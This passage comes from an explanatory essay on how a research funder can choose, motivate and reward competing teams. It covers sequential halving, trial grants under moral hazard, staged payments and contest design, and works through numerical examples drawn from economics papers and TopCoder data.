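Such comparisons take many projects if the teams are close in ability. Suppose one team succeeds in 60% of its projects and another in 50%. After ten projects each, the better team is ahead only about two-thirds of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. After a hundred each, it is ahead about 92% of the time. The number of projects needed grows with one over the square of the gap in success rates, so a gap half as large takes four times as many projects.

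For this reason, a funder with many applicants shouldn't test them all equally. Suppose six more teams apply, each of which succeeds in only 20% of its projects. By Audibert and colleagues' measure, the two leading teams need about 100 tests each, because the gap between them is 0.1. The six weak teams need only about 6 each, because their gap is 0.4. The total is about 240 tests, compared with 800 if every team gets 100. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they show how many tests an even division wastes on clearly weaker teams.

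The funder doesn't know in advance which teams those are, but it can find out as it goes by using sequential halving, a procedure from *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013). The funder divides its trial money equally among several rounds. In each round, it gives every remaining team the same amount and then drops the half that performed worse. With eight teams and 24 units for trials, there are three rounds of 8 units.

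| Round | Teams | Units per team | Total received by each surviving team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

An even division would give every team 3 units. Halving spends 7 on each of the two finalists, which are the hardest to choose between, and only 1 on each of the four teams eliminated first. If the funder started with 100 units, it still has 76 for the winner.

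Halving can eliminate a good team early because of one unlucky result. Suppose the best team's results are on average one standard deviation better than those of the other seven, so its lead is as large as the typical effect of luck on one unit's work. If luck follows the usual bell curve, the first cut eliminates the best team 18% of the time. Halving still selects the best team 66% of the time if the funder judges each round on its new results alone, compared with 63% for an even division. The advantage is small here because the seven weaker teams are all equally good. When most applicants are far behind, a short first round removes them at little risk and leaves more money for comparing the close contenders.

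*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) calls halving near-optimal when luck affects every option equally, and adapts it to cases where some results are noisier than others. A team that runs quick laboratory tests may be much easier to judge than one that attempts a single risky experiment. If both get the same trial, the funder may drop the second team on almost no evidence.

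Halving also needs a minimum budget. With eight teams and three rounds, the funder needs at least 24 units for trials to give every team a whole unit under the schedule. *Box Thirding* (2026) deals with budgets too small to test every option properly, where the best one may lose because nobody tried it. A funder that may lose part of its budget halfway can't plan the rounds in advance. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) proposes a method for such cases that works when the total is unknown and never discards earlier results.

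### When to stop testing

Procedures like halving take the trial budget as given, so the funder still has to decide its size. A scientist comparing two treatments normally chooses a sample large enough to keep the risk of error below a fixed level, such as 5%. That is usually too strict for a funder, because it treats confusing two nearly equal teams as just as serious as confusing a brilliant team with a hopeless one. A funder that picks a team almost as good as the best has lost very little. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) therefore studies how well halving finds a good option, which needn't be the best.

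*Test & Roll* (2018) applies the same reasoning to companies that test two advertisements on part of a mailing list before sending one to everybody else. The company earns less, on average, from each test customer who sees the weaker advertisement. The most profitable test is therefore far smaller than a conventional sample-size calculation would give, even though the company picks the weaker advertisement more often with a smaller test. The best size depends on how many customers will get the chosen advertisement afterwards.

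Before each further round of trials, a funder can estimate how likely another result is to change its choice of team, and how much more the main grant would achieve if it did. Two finalists that still look equal after several rounds are probably close in ability, so choosing the better one would gain little. At that point, it is cheaper to pick either one than to pay for another round.

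## What changes when the funder cannot make the teams work?

When teams can choose to make little effort, trying one team and switching if it fails may no longer work. In Mattozzi and Michelucci's model, the funder should instead give both teams equal trial grants, unless work is so burdensome that no trial is useful, in which case it should give the whole budget to one team. Very small grants also become a worse idea, because a team with little chance of success may decide not to try. Paying in instalments can restore some of the lost motivation.

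### Why funding one team first breaks down

The foundation again has 100 units and two teams, exactly one of which is able, and it must give the main grant to a single team. The able team's chance of success is still 0.8 times the square root of the share of the budget it receives. But each team now decides in each period whether to work, and money given to a team that shirks achieves nothing. Only the teams know which of them is able, though the foundation sees afterwards who worked.

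A team wins if it succeeds in the second period. If neither succeeds, each has a 50% chance of winning. The prize might be a long-term contract that somebody has to get even if there is no vaccine. The prize is worth 1 to either team, and working for one period costs a fraction of that.

The weak team can never produce a vaccine, but it still wants the main grant because that keeps the money from its rival. Suppose the foundation has spent 21 units on a trial and has 79 left for the main grant. If the able team gets the grant, it succeeds 71% of the time, so the weak team wins 14% of the time. If the weak team gets the grant, neither team succeeds and the weak team wins half the time. Getting the grant therefore raises the weak team's chance of winning by 36 percentage points.

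Now suppose the foundation gives the 21 units to team A, as it did when every team worked hard. At any effort cost below 0.36, a weak A does better by doing the opposite of what the foundation expects. If the foundation expects A to work only if A is able, it will treat work as proof of ability and give A the main grant even after a failed trial, so a weak A would work too. If the foundation instead expects A to work whether or not it is able, it will count a failure against A and give the main grant to B. A weak A is certain to fail, so it would not work.

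Mattozzi and Michelucci conclude that no trial grant to one team alone can work, but their proof covers only teams that always work or always shirk in a given situation. A weak team could also work some of the time and shirk the rest. With an effort cost of 0.05, everyone's expectations are consistent if a weak A works 63% of the time and the foundation gives A the main grant 14% of the time when A has worked hard but failed. The chance of a vaccine is then 49%, the same as without moral hazard. A trial grant to one team can therefore work in this case, though it would be hard to run a grant programme on such a fine balance.

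### Equal trial grants

If both teams receive the same trial grant, the best arrangement depends on how burdensome effort is. The table follows Mattozzi and Michelucci's formulas but omits the lobby's extra gain from having backed the winner.

| Effort cost per period | Total spent on trials | Who works in the trial | Chance of a vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | Both teams | 45% |
| 0.08 | 53 | Only the able team | 55% |
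| 0.10 | 40 | Only the able team | 62% |
| 0.15 | 12 | Only the able team | 75% |
| 0.19 | 1 | Only the able team | 80% |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 0 | No trial | 40% |

When effort costs less than about 0.06, both teams work. The foundation rules out any team it sees shirking, so the weak team works to keep its chance of the main grant. If both teams then fail, the foundation can't tell them apart and must choose at random, which gives the weak team an even chance of the main grant. The result is the same as for equal trial grants without moral hazard.

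When effort costs between about 0.06 and 0.20, the foundation can do better by making the trial grants large enough to discourage the weak team. Only the able team then works, and because the foundation sees who worked, it learns for certain which team is able, even if the trial fails. This screening gives the foundation much better information than the trial results would.

To see how large the grants must be, consider what the weak team would gain by working too. Let *s* be the share of the budget spent on both trials together. Imitation helps only if the able team's trial fails, which has probability 1 − 0.8√(*s*/2), and the coin then lands the weak team's way. The main grant would in that case raise its chance of winning by 0.4√(1 − *s*). Its average gain from imitating is therefore

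½ × (1 − 0.8√(*s*/2)) × 0.4√(1 − *s*).

The weak team gives up once this gain is no larger than the cost of the effort. A bigger trial lowers the gain because it makes the able team more likely to prove itself and leaves a smaller main grant to compete for. If the effort costs 0.10, each team needs about 20 units in the trial. The able team then fails its trial 64% of the time, so an imitator would get the main grant 32% of the time. That grant would raise the imitator's chance of winning by 31 points, so the gain is 32% of 31 points, or about 0.10, which equals the cost of the effort.

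At a cost of 0.06, screening takes 68 units. That leaves so little for the main grant that the chance of a vaccine is only 45%, no better than when both teams work. At lower costs, screening is possible but too expensive.

At a cost of 0.20 or more, the able team won't work in a trial either. If neither team works, the foundation tosses a coin, so the able team already has an even chance of the main grant. Proving itself would make the grant certain, but that gain is worth at most 0.20. The foundation should then wait and give all 100 units to a team picked at random. An able team that gets the whole budget still works if the cost is no more than 0.40.

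Mattozzi and Michelucci present their results as an explanation for why some donors support both sides in US elections. In the 2012 presidential campaign, Deloitte gave 43% of its contributions to Barack Obama and 57% to Mitt Romney, which fits the model only loosely. In the model, both sides get equal amounts during an early trial and one side gets everything after that, so a 43/57 division would mean that Deloitte spent 86% of its money on the trial. The foundation never spends more than 68% on it. Citigroup's 70/30 division in 2008 fits better, since it implies 60%.

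### Why costlier effort can help the funder

The foundation benefits from a higher effort cost when that cost is between 0.06 and 0.20. For example, as the effort cost rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the money needed for screening falls from 40 units to 12 and the chance of a vaccine rises from 62% to 75%. The weak team gives up sooner when imitation is more burdensome, so the foundation needs less money to discourage it.

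For the same reason, a more valuable prize can hurt the funder. The formulas depend only on the ratio of the effort cost to the value of winning. If effort costs 0.10 and the value of winning doubles from 1 to 2, the teams behave as though effort cost 0.05 and winning were still worth 1. Imitation becomes so attractive that the foundation has to let both teams work, and the chance of a vaccine drops from 62% to 45%.

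A real funder would have to guess the effort cost, and guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. Suppose it spends 12 units on trials because it thinks effort costs 0.15. If the true cost is 0.10, the weak team will imitate the able one and the chance of a vaccine will be 45% instead of 62%. If the funder guesses too low and spends 40 units when 12 would do, screening still works, and the chance is 62% instead of 75%, which is far better than guessing which team is able.

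These results again depend on the rule that only one team can get the main grant. With an even split and no trial, the able team would work at any effort cost below 0.28, and the chance of a vaccine would be 57%. Among the arrangements in the table, only screening can give a higher chance.

### What if the funder can't see who worked?

Two of the model's assumptions make screening look easier than it would be in research. The first is that the able team bears the cost of effort in the second period even if it doesn't get the main grant. This is reasonable for a politician, who must campaign even without a particular lobby's money, but a laboratory that misses out on the main grant is more likely to stop work on the project. Losing then saves the able team the effort, so it has less reason to prove itself in the trial. As a result, screening works only up to an effort cost of about 0.11 and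 gives at best a 65% chance of a vaccine, rather than nearly 80%. The table's rows for 0.15 and 0.19 no longer apply.

The other assumption is that the foundation sees each team's effort, although it can't write a contract about it. If the foundation sees only whether a trial succeeded, it can't screen teams by effort at all, because an able team that worked and was unlucky looks just like a weak team that did nothing.

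But funding one team first now works again. If nobody can see team A work, a weak A gains nothing by imitating an able one, so it shirks and fails. An able A works, because it gets the main grant only if it succeeds. With a trial grant of 21 units, that prospect motivates an able A up to an effort cost of just under 0.10, assuming again that a team without the main grant stops work. A larger trial grant raises this limit slightly, to about 0.104. Above that, the foundation should give the whole budget to one team.

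Seeing effort helps the foundation a lot at some effort costs and can hurt it at others. When effort costs 0.10, a foundation that sees effort has a 62% chance of a vaccine, and one that sees only results has about 48%. When effort costs 0.05, a foundation that sees only results can get a 49% chance by funding one team first, whereas one that also sees effort gets 45% from equal trial grants. The practical rule is to test both teams when programme officers can judge how seriously each one worked, and one team at a time when they see only results.

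The rules on unspent money also matter. Mattozzi and Michelucci assume that teams can't carry trial money over to the second period. If they could, an able team might save some of its trial grant for the second period, when a success would win the contest, making the trial less informative about the team's ability. The funder would then do better to offer only as much trial money as it expects the team to spend.

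### When a small grant discourages effort

In the model so far, a team works partly to impress the funder. But a team also needs to believe that its work is likely to produce something, and that depends on how much money it has. *Resource Allocation Among Competing Innovators* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2020) studies a funder that divides limited resources among innovators who may later sell rival products. Each innovator works only if it expects its profit to cover the cost of its effort. As the funder's resources grow, the best number of innovators to fund may first rise and then fall.

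A small example reproduces the pattern. Suppose a funder backs two equally able teams and splits the profits from each team's product evenly with that team. Working costs a team 0.1 and gives it a probability √(*x*/100) of success, where *x* is its grant. A successful product earns 1 if it is alone on the market and 0.25 if it competes with the other team's product.

| Budget | Total profit, one team funded | Total profit, two teams funded | At least one success, one team funded | At least one success, two teams funded |
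|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.24 | 0 | 24% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 45% | 53% |
| 60 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 77% | 80% |

With a budget of 6, two teams would get 3 units each and succeed at most 17% of the time. At those odds, half the profit is worth less than 0.1, so neither team works. A single team with all 6 units has a 24% chance of success, which is enough for it to work. With a budget of 20, both teams choose to work, and funding both protects better against failure. With a budget of 60, a single team is already likely to succeed and a second success would mostly destroy profits, so a funder that wants profit should go back to funding one team.

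In this example, no team works for a grant of less than 4 units, even though returns diminish from the first unit and there is no set-up cost. To an outside observer, this minimum looks just like the one created by the set-up cost discussed earlier, but it has a different cause and changes with the team's circumstances. If effort cost twice as much, the minimum would be four times as large, or 16 units. If the team kept all of its profit instead of half, the minimum would be 1 unit.

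The fall at large budgets appears when competition in the market is moderate, according to a summary of the work by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). Gao and colleagues report that the fall still occurs if the funder chooses how to share the profits, or if the funder's resources are costly.

Huang (2021), one of the co-authors, illustrates the danger in a policy brief with the same title. In China, 162 bike-sharing companies attracted more than 2 billion yuan and then competed until rides were almost free. Fewer than ten were still active in 2019. He also warns of duplication when funders don't coordinate. In Hong Kong, one publicly backed body funded Lalamove and another funded Gogovan, though both companies had the same idea of matching van drivers with customers.

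### Results for nonprofit funders

A foundation or research council has no reason to protect anybody's profits. Gao and colleagues examine four other goals it might have: the most successes, the best chance of at least one success, the greatest benefit to consumers, and the greatest benefit to society as a whole. The published version of *Resource Allocation Among Competing Innovators* finds that a nonprofit funder tends to spread its money more widely than a profit-seeking one. In the example, with a budget of 60, a funder that wants profit should back one team. A funder that wants at least one success should back two, which raises the chance from 77% to 80%. A funder that wants the most successes should also back two, because two teams produce 1.1 successes on average and one produces 0.8.

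Nonprofit funders still have to worry about whether teams will put in effort. With a budget of 6, funding both teams produces nothing, whatever the funder's goal. Huang therefore advises nonprofit funders with small budgets to concentrate their money. He would leave bike-sharing to private investors and vaccine development in a pandemic to nonprofit funders, because a successful vaccine is worth far more to society than the profit it brings.

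For basic research, the advice about small budgets is probably more useful than the advice about large ones. Two groups that prove the same theorem don't compete on price, but they may well compete for credit. A group that expects a better-funded rival to publish first therefore has a similar reason not to try.

### Releasing the money in stages

Once a team has its whole grant, the funder has little influence over it. Carnehl and colleagues quote a concern from an earlier paper that grantees will "take the money and run". The simplest remedy is to pay in instalments and end the payments if the team stops working.

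Suppose a grant is worth 10 to a team, in salaries, equipment and prestige, and the promised work takes 6 in effort on the same scale. If the funder pays everything up front, and the team cares about nothing else, it has no reason to work. Now suppose the funder pays half up front and the rest only if the team has done the first half of the work. That half takes 3 in effort and secures a payment worth 5, so the team does it. The team then skips the second half, because no further payment depends on it. With five equal instalments it does four fifths of the work, and with ten it does nine tenths. Smaller instalments reduce the amount of work left undone but never eliminate it, and each additional instalment requires another review.

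Something beyond the last instalment has to motivate the last stretch of work, and the obvious candidate is another grant. Carnehl and colleagues set out a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which a funder gives a grant to every first-time applicant and afterwards funds only those who delivered. Let *v* be the value of a grant to the researcher, *κ* the cost of doing the work, *r* the rate at which the researcher discounts future years, and *λ* the chance of having a fundable idea in any given year. The researcher works if

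*λ* ≥ *rκ* / (*v* − *κ*).

With the same values of 10 for the grant and 6 for the burden of the work, and a discount rate of 10%, researchers work if they have at least a 15% chance of a new idea each year. The others take one grant, deliver nothing and never get another. The rule deals with both hidden ability and moral hazard, but it wastes one grant on each unproductive researcher. It becomes much weaker when the burden of the work is close to the value of the grant. If the burden is 9 instead of 6, only researchers with at least a 90% chance of a new idea each year will do the work.

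Carnehl and colleagues point out that the threat is also weaker if researchers can go to another funder or rarely need outside money. A funder with a single fixed sum can promise future grants only by holding back part of that sum now.

A funder can also get honest applications by threatening a penalty. Carnehl and colleagues describe work by Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk in which the funder learns how good the winner was only after the award, and can then end the grant early or bar the winner from applying again. The funder asks applicants whether they are above a certain standard. It shortlists everyone who says yes, gives those who say no a smaller chance of being shortlisted, and picks the winner from the shortlist by lottery.

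The funder has to give applicants who admit to being below the standard some chance of winning, because otherwise they would lie. Suppose that applicants who claim to meet the standard win 20% of the time, and that a winner caught lying still keeps 40% of the grant's value. A lie is then worth 8% of a grant, so an honest weak applicant needs at least an 8% chance of winning. A harsher penalty lets the funder give fewer grants to weak teams.

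### Deadlines, milestones and inspections

Funders often find it harder to see whether a team worked than these schemes assume. A funder that sees only whether the project is finished can't tell bad luck from idleness. Economists have studied how to reward a team in this situation, but grants seldom include a bonus for success. Carnehl and colleagues therefore treat the results as a benchmark and suggest that access to future grants could replace bonuses.

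In a model by Green and Taylor, the best contract has a fixed deadline and a larger reward for finishing sooner. A team that finishes a three-year project after one year gives up two years of funding, which it could have kept by blaming bad luck for a delay, so the reward has to make up for that loss. A funder that takes back unspent money on completion without offering such a reward therefore gives teams a reason to delay.

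Teams also grow more pessimistic with each month without success if nobody knows whether their project is feasible. In Moroni's version of the problem, the best reward is still constant up to the deadline. A rising reward might keep a discouraged team going, but a team that expected a higher reward later would put off the work.

The answer changes again if the team can find out privately that its project will work. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), the best contract has two stages. During the research stage, the bonus for success is high enough that the team works even if it doesn't yet know whether the project is promising. That bonus has to rise over time, because the team has less and less left to learn from another attempt. In the development stage, the bonus drops to a low, constant level, just enough to make the work worthwhile for a team that knows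 its project will succeed. A team that has found nothing by then chooses to stop, so the funder doesn't need to identify the hopeless projects itself.

Green and Taylor also consider projects with an intermediate step that the funder can't verify, such as a laboratory method that has to work before the main experiment can begin. They recommend a soft deadline for the first step and a hard one for the second.

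Strict milestones encourage teams to choose safe projects, which can be a drawback. In a model by Manso, a funder that wants teams to attempt something risky has to tolerate early failure and reward long-run success. A survey of US professors by Myers and Tham provides some evidence for this. Longer grants encouraged riskier projects, but only among professors with long-term job security. A postdoctoral researcher who needs a publication before the next job application may choose the safe project even if the funder is patient. Carnehl and colleagues mention both studies when discussing how grants affect project choice.

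A funder may be able to inspect a team's past work, but only at a cost. Ball and Knoepfle find that it should inspect at fixed intervals when the team's effort makes a breakthrough more likely, and at random times when the effort prevents a breakdown, as with the maintenance of a telescope.

A review can also inform the funder about the project. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026) considers a team that knows more than the funder about the quality of its project and cares only about its total funding over two periods. After a bad review, the funder should give better projects less money than worse ones, and sometimes it should do so even after a good review. This is possible because the team cares only about the total, so the funder can move money between the periods without giving the team a reason to misreport. The result would be less convincing for a laboratory that has to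 pay its staff every month.

How much a funder should hold back for later also depends on the size of its budget. *The Design of Optimal Dependency and Rewards* (2025) studies how to use a fixed budget to motivate a worker over two periods when the worker's costs vary. With a larger budget, the worker is more likely to find performing in both periods worthwhile, and the funder should reward continued effort.

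## Does competition make teams work harder?

Competition makes teams work harder when they are evenly matched and each has a real chance of winning. Admitting more teams usually raises total effort but lowers each team's effort, and when one team is much stronger than its rival, both work less. A funder can partly offset these effects by choosing how many teams to admit, how to divide the reward, and what to tell teams about each other's progress.

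### The Tullock contest

Suppose a funder offers a reward worth 100 to whichever team wins it. Each team chooses how much effort to put in, measured in the same units as the reward. In Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, a team's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a team that puts in 30 against a rival's 10 has a 75% chance of winning.

If a team puts in *x* and its rivals together put in *y*, its average gain is

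100*x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

One more unit of effort raises the team's average winnings by 100*y* / (*x* + *y*)², and the team stops when that falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Two equal teams put in the same amount, so *y* = *x* and the condition becomes 25/*x* = 1. Each team spends 25. With *n* equal teams, the same calculation gives

*x* = 100(*n* − 1) / *n*².

| Equal teams | Effort per team | Total effort | Average gain per team |
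|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 1.0 |

A team with no rival would do almost no work, because any effort would win. Adding a second team therefore raises total effort the most. Each team after that adds less, and the total never reaches 100 because the reward is worth 100 and the teams won't put in more than that.

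Whether a funder should prefer ten teams that each put in 9 units of effort to two that each put in 25 depends on the research. Suppose each unit of effort produces one idea of random quality, and the team with the best idea wins. Every idea is equally likely to be the best, so a team's chance of winning is its share of the ideas, as in Tullock's model. The best of 90 ideas will usually be better than the best of 50, regardless of which teams had them. But if the problem needs one team's sustained work, ten teams that each put in less effort may all fail. And when teams put their effort into persuading the funder, as with writing proposals, more effort is wasteful.

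How hard teams work also depends on how closely the award follows effort. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) sets out a general version in which a team's chance of winning is proportional to its effort raised to a power *r*, multiplied by a measure of its efficiency. If the reward is worth 100, two equal teams each put in effort worth 12.5 when *r* = 0.5. When *r* = 2, they each put in 50, so their combined effort equals the full value of the reward.

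### Unequal rivals

Now suppose that a unit of effort costs the stronger team 1 and the weaker team 3. The stronger team stops adding effort when 100*y* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1, and the weaker one stops when 100*x* / (*x* + *y*)² = 3. Dividing one condition by the other gives *x* = 3*y*, so the stronger team puts in 18.75 units of effort and the weaker team 6.25.

Both teams would work harder against a rival with the same costs as their own. The stronger team would then spend 25, and the weaker would spend 8.33. When they face each other, the weaker team spends less because catching up is expensive, so the stronger team can also spend less and still win three times out of four.

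This gives a funder a reason to pair teams of similar ability. If two strong teams and two weak ones compete in two contests, each with a reward of 100, pairing each strong team with a weak one produces a total effort of 50. Pairing them by ability produces 66.7, a third more. But a weak team is then certain to win one of the rewards.

A weak team may also drop out. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a formula for who takes part when any number of unequal contestants compete. If two strong teams each put in 25 units of effort, a newcomer's first unit gives it about a 2% chance of winning, which is worth 2, so a team whose effort costs 3 a unit stays out. If the funder adds a second strong team to the original unequal pair, the weak team therefore drops out, but total effort doubles from 25 to 50.

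*Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) describes it as common wisdom that unequal ability discourages both sides, but finds that the actual effort of higher-ability contestants departs from the model's prediction. One possible explanation it offers is that they don't foresee how much a weaker rival will slacken. It may therefore be safer to assume that unequal ability discourages the weaker side than that it discourages the stronger one.

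### Handicapping the stronger team

A funder can give both teams an even chance of winning by counting each unit of the weaker team's effort three times. Each team then works as hard as it would against an equal. The stronger team's effort is 25 and the weaker team's is 8.33, so total effort rises from 25 to 33.3. In 2003, Che and Gale modeled a buyer who invites firms to innovate and then to bid prices for their innovations. They likewise found it best to handicap the more efficient firm.

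A handicap does little harm if the reward is a medal or money the winner can spend as it likes. It does much more harm if the reward is a research grant, because it raises the weaker team's chance of getting the grant from a quarter to a half.

The funder also needs to know which team is stronger. If it gives the advantage to the stronger team by mistake, that team wins 90% of the time and the two teams put in only 9 and 3 units of effort. A handicap therefore raises average effort only if the funder is at least 61% sure which team is stronger. When reviewers can barely tell the applicants apart, it is better not to handicap either team.

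### Rank-order tournaments

Tullock's model doesn't explain why the team that worked harder sometimes loses. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament model, it loses because of luck. Each team's result is its effort plus a random amount, the funder sees only the results, and the team with the better result wins.

Suppose the reward is again 100, luck adds anything between −10 and 10 with equal likelihood, and effort becomes steadily more burdensome, so that the fifth unit costs about 5 and the tenth about 10. When two equal teams put in the same effort, one more unit raises a team's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5. Each team therefore puts in 5 units. The general rule for two teams is

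(winner's reward − loser's reward) × (rise in the chance of winning per unit of effort) = cost of the last unit.

The rewards affect effort only through the gap between them. If the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, the gap is 40 and effort falls to 2 units, though the funder still pays out 100. Effort also falls when luck plays a larger part. If the winner gets the full 100 but the range of luck doubles, to between −20 and 20, an extra unit of effort changes the outcome half as often and effort falls to 2.5. A review panel whose scores are largely noise therefore gives teams little reason to work, even when the reward is large.

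Unequal teams put in less effort here too. If one team starts 10 units ahead and luck ranges from −10 to 10, each team puts in 2.5 units of effort instead of the 5 it would put in against an equal, because extra effort is less likely to decide the result. With a head start of 15, effort falls to 1.25. Doubling the range of luck would then raise it to about 1.6, because the weaker team would have a better chance of an upset. Precise judging therefore works best when teams are equal, but some uncertainty may increase effort when they are very unequal.

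### How many teams to admit

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) reports that economists have generally advised against open entry because each added entrant lowers the others' chances of winning and so their incentive to invest. It cites a model by Taylor (1995), in which research continues until a fixed closing date, and single-round models by Fullerton and McAfee (1999) and by Che and Gale. In the single-round models, the ideal number of entrants is two. A smaller contest is also cheaper to run and judge.

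Tullock's model alone doesn't lead to that advice, because total effort always rises with the number of equal teams. Set-up costs change this. Suppose the funder has a budget of 100 and must pay each team's set-up cost before using the rest as the reward. If setting up costs 10 per team, three teams produce the most total effort, 46.7. If it costs 20, two teams produce the most, 30, compared with 26.7 for three. Two teams are best whenever the set-up cost per team exceeds about a sixth of the budget.

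A funder that limits entry to the applicants it thinks are best may reduce the effort they make. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (2022) studies contests in which contestants cannot recover their effort, whether they win or lose, and each knows its own ability but must guess its rivals'. If the organiser admits only the strongest, a contestant that gets in learns that its rivals are strong too. Every admitted contestant puts in no more effort than it would in an open contest, and sometimes less. This result assumes that the organiser can rank the applicants correctly. Teams on a shortlist drawn at random would learn nothing about each other's ability from being chosen.

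The case for funding more teams is stronger when the funder wants one outstanding result and luck plays a large part. Suppose luck in the tournament model follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Two teams put in 2.8 units of effort each, and the better result averages 8.5. Ten teams put in only 1.5 each, but the best result averages 16.9 because the funder has ten chances of a lucky one. If the standard deviation is 5, the gain is much smaller, with the best result averaging 8.5 for two teams and 10.8 for ten.

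In 1418, for instance, the office in charge of building Florence's cathedral invited anyone to propose a way to build its dome, a problem that had gone unsolved for 50 years. It received more than a dozen designs and, after more than a year, chose one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. If the office had invited only two established builders, it would probably have missed him.

### Evidence from software contests

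Boudreau and colleagues tested these opposing effects using records from 2001 to 2007 of contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write software. In these contests, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Every room received the same problems, but entrants competed mainly with others in their own room. Room sizes varied because entrants didn't arrive in multiples of 20 and some failed to turn up. The researchers could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, adjusting for the programmers' past ratings. They had 9,661 observations on 645 problems.

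Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by about 5 points, from a typical average of 283. At that rate, going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower the average by about 25 points, or 9%. Scores fell throughout the distribution, as one would expect if everyone tried less hard.

But adding competitors hurt the best score less than the others, and whether the best score rose or fell depended on the problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single field with a standard method of solution. In one, programmers had to work out how far a stack of playing cards could extend over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined several fields, so it was less clear how to approach them. One about basketball strategy drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed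 the tests. Adding competitors improved the best result on the more uncertain problems but lowered it on the less uncertain ones, where the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of extra attempts. Added rivals also reduced effort less when the problem was more uncertain.

For a research funder, these results are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study can't show what happens when a funder admits ten teams instead of two. Effort here means concentration over 75 minutes, which the researchers inferred from scores. Adding a TopCoder entrant also cost the organisers almost nothing, whereas adding a research team may mean paying for a laboratory.

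A later study of TopCoder, *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, suggests that contestants' responses to competition vary widely around the average. It covered 2,775 contestants in 755 contests with random assignment. Most did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A summary by the Innovation Growth Lab adds that the least skilled hardly reacted. The response became more negative as skill rose, until it turned upwards near the top.

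This pattern fits *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, which disputes a 2008 argument that every contestant works less when more enter. With more entrants, the best rival result is likely to be better, so a highly expert contestant may have to work harder to beat it. A funder that cares mainly about its best team's output therefore has less reason to avoid a large field than average effort would suggest.

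### One reward or several

A single reward gives a team the most to gain from coming first, while a second or third reward gives more teams a reason to keep trying. Moldovanu and Sela argue for a single reward in contests without luck, but their argument may fail if each additional bit of effort is harder than the last. Several rewards may then be better, as Drugov and Ryvkin note in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (2018).

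Drugov and Ryvkin study how to divide a fixed sum to get the most total effort from equally able teams whose results depend on effort and luck. They find that the best division depends on how common extreme luck is. Suppose there are ten teams and luck follows the bell curve. Because the curve is symmetric, a little extra effort raises a team's chance of coming first by as much as it lowers its chance of coming last. Coming first is worth 100 if there is a single reward of 100, but avoiding last place is worth only 11.1 if that sum is split into nine equal rewards. If the burden of effort grows as in the earlier example, nine rewards produce one ninth of the effort that a single reward does.

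Luck may instead follow a power law, where huge successes are rare but far from impossible, as with book sales. If luck twice as good is a quarter as common, their formula gives the opposite result, with nine equal rewards producing about 2.3 times as much effort as one. A little more effort almost never changes who comes first, because the top results lie so far apart, but it often changes who comes last, because most of the other results lie close together near the bottom. If the tail is heavy only among the best results, an intermediate number of rewards can be optimal.

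Teams can also choose how much risk to take, for instance by pursuing a speculative method instead of a proven one. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) models equally able teams that can add any gamble to their effort, as long as it leaves their average result unchanged. In this model, winner-take-all produces at least as much effort as any other division, however the burden of effort grows as teams work harder. If each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, winner-take-all produces the same effort as other divisions, because teams respond to a different division by changing their gambles, not their effort.

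A funder that wants to learn which teams are able may still prefer more equal rewards. Kim and colleagues describe related work by Fang and Noe, in which contestants of different ability compete for promotion and choose only how much risk to take. Under less competitive rules, they gambled less, so the results were a better guide to ability. A large single reward encourages weak teams to try long shots, some of which will succeed.

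Letina and colleagues explain why the advice changes so much from one model to the next. Most papers fix how closely the award follows effort and vary only the rewards. Under that approach, a single reward works best in a Tullock contest, where effort affects the outcome only gradually. If the hardest worker is certain to win and effort becomes steadily more burdensome, it is better to reward everyone but the last. When the organiser can choose both features, and the teams are equally able and not fond of risk, the best design gives equal rewards to all but one team and makes the award follow effort only moderately closely. One way to do this is to cap the effort that counts, as a funder would by telling applicants how much preliminary work is enough and ignoring anything beyond that.

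### Shares in proportion to results

The funder could also divide the reward in proportion to what each team produces. Tullock's model also describes this case if the teams care only about their average winnings, because half of the money is then worth as much to them as a 50% chance of all of it. The table compares proportional division with a contest in which the team that puts in more effort always takes everything. The winner-take-all figures are averages because teams in such a contest do best to vary their effort unpredictably.

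| Weaker team's cost per unit of effort (stronger team's is 1) | Total effort, proportional shares | Total effort, winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 5.5 |

Winner-take-all funding does better than proportional shares until the burden of effort is about 2.4 times as great for the weaker team as for the stronger. Beyond that, the weaker team seldom tries to win the whole budget because it has so little chance, while a proportional share still pays it something for each unit it produces.

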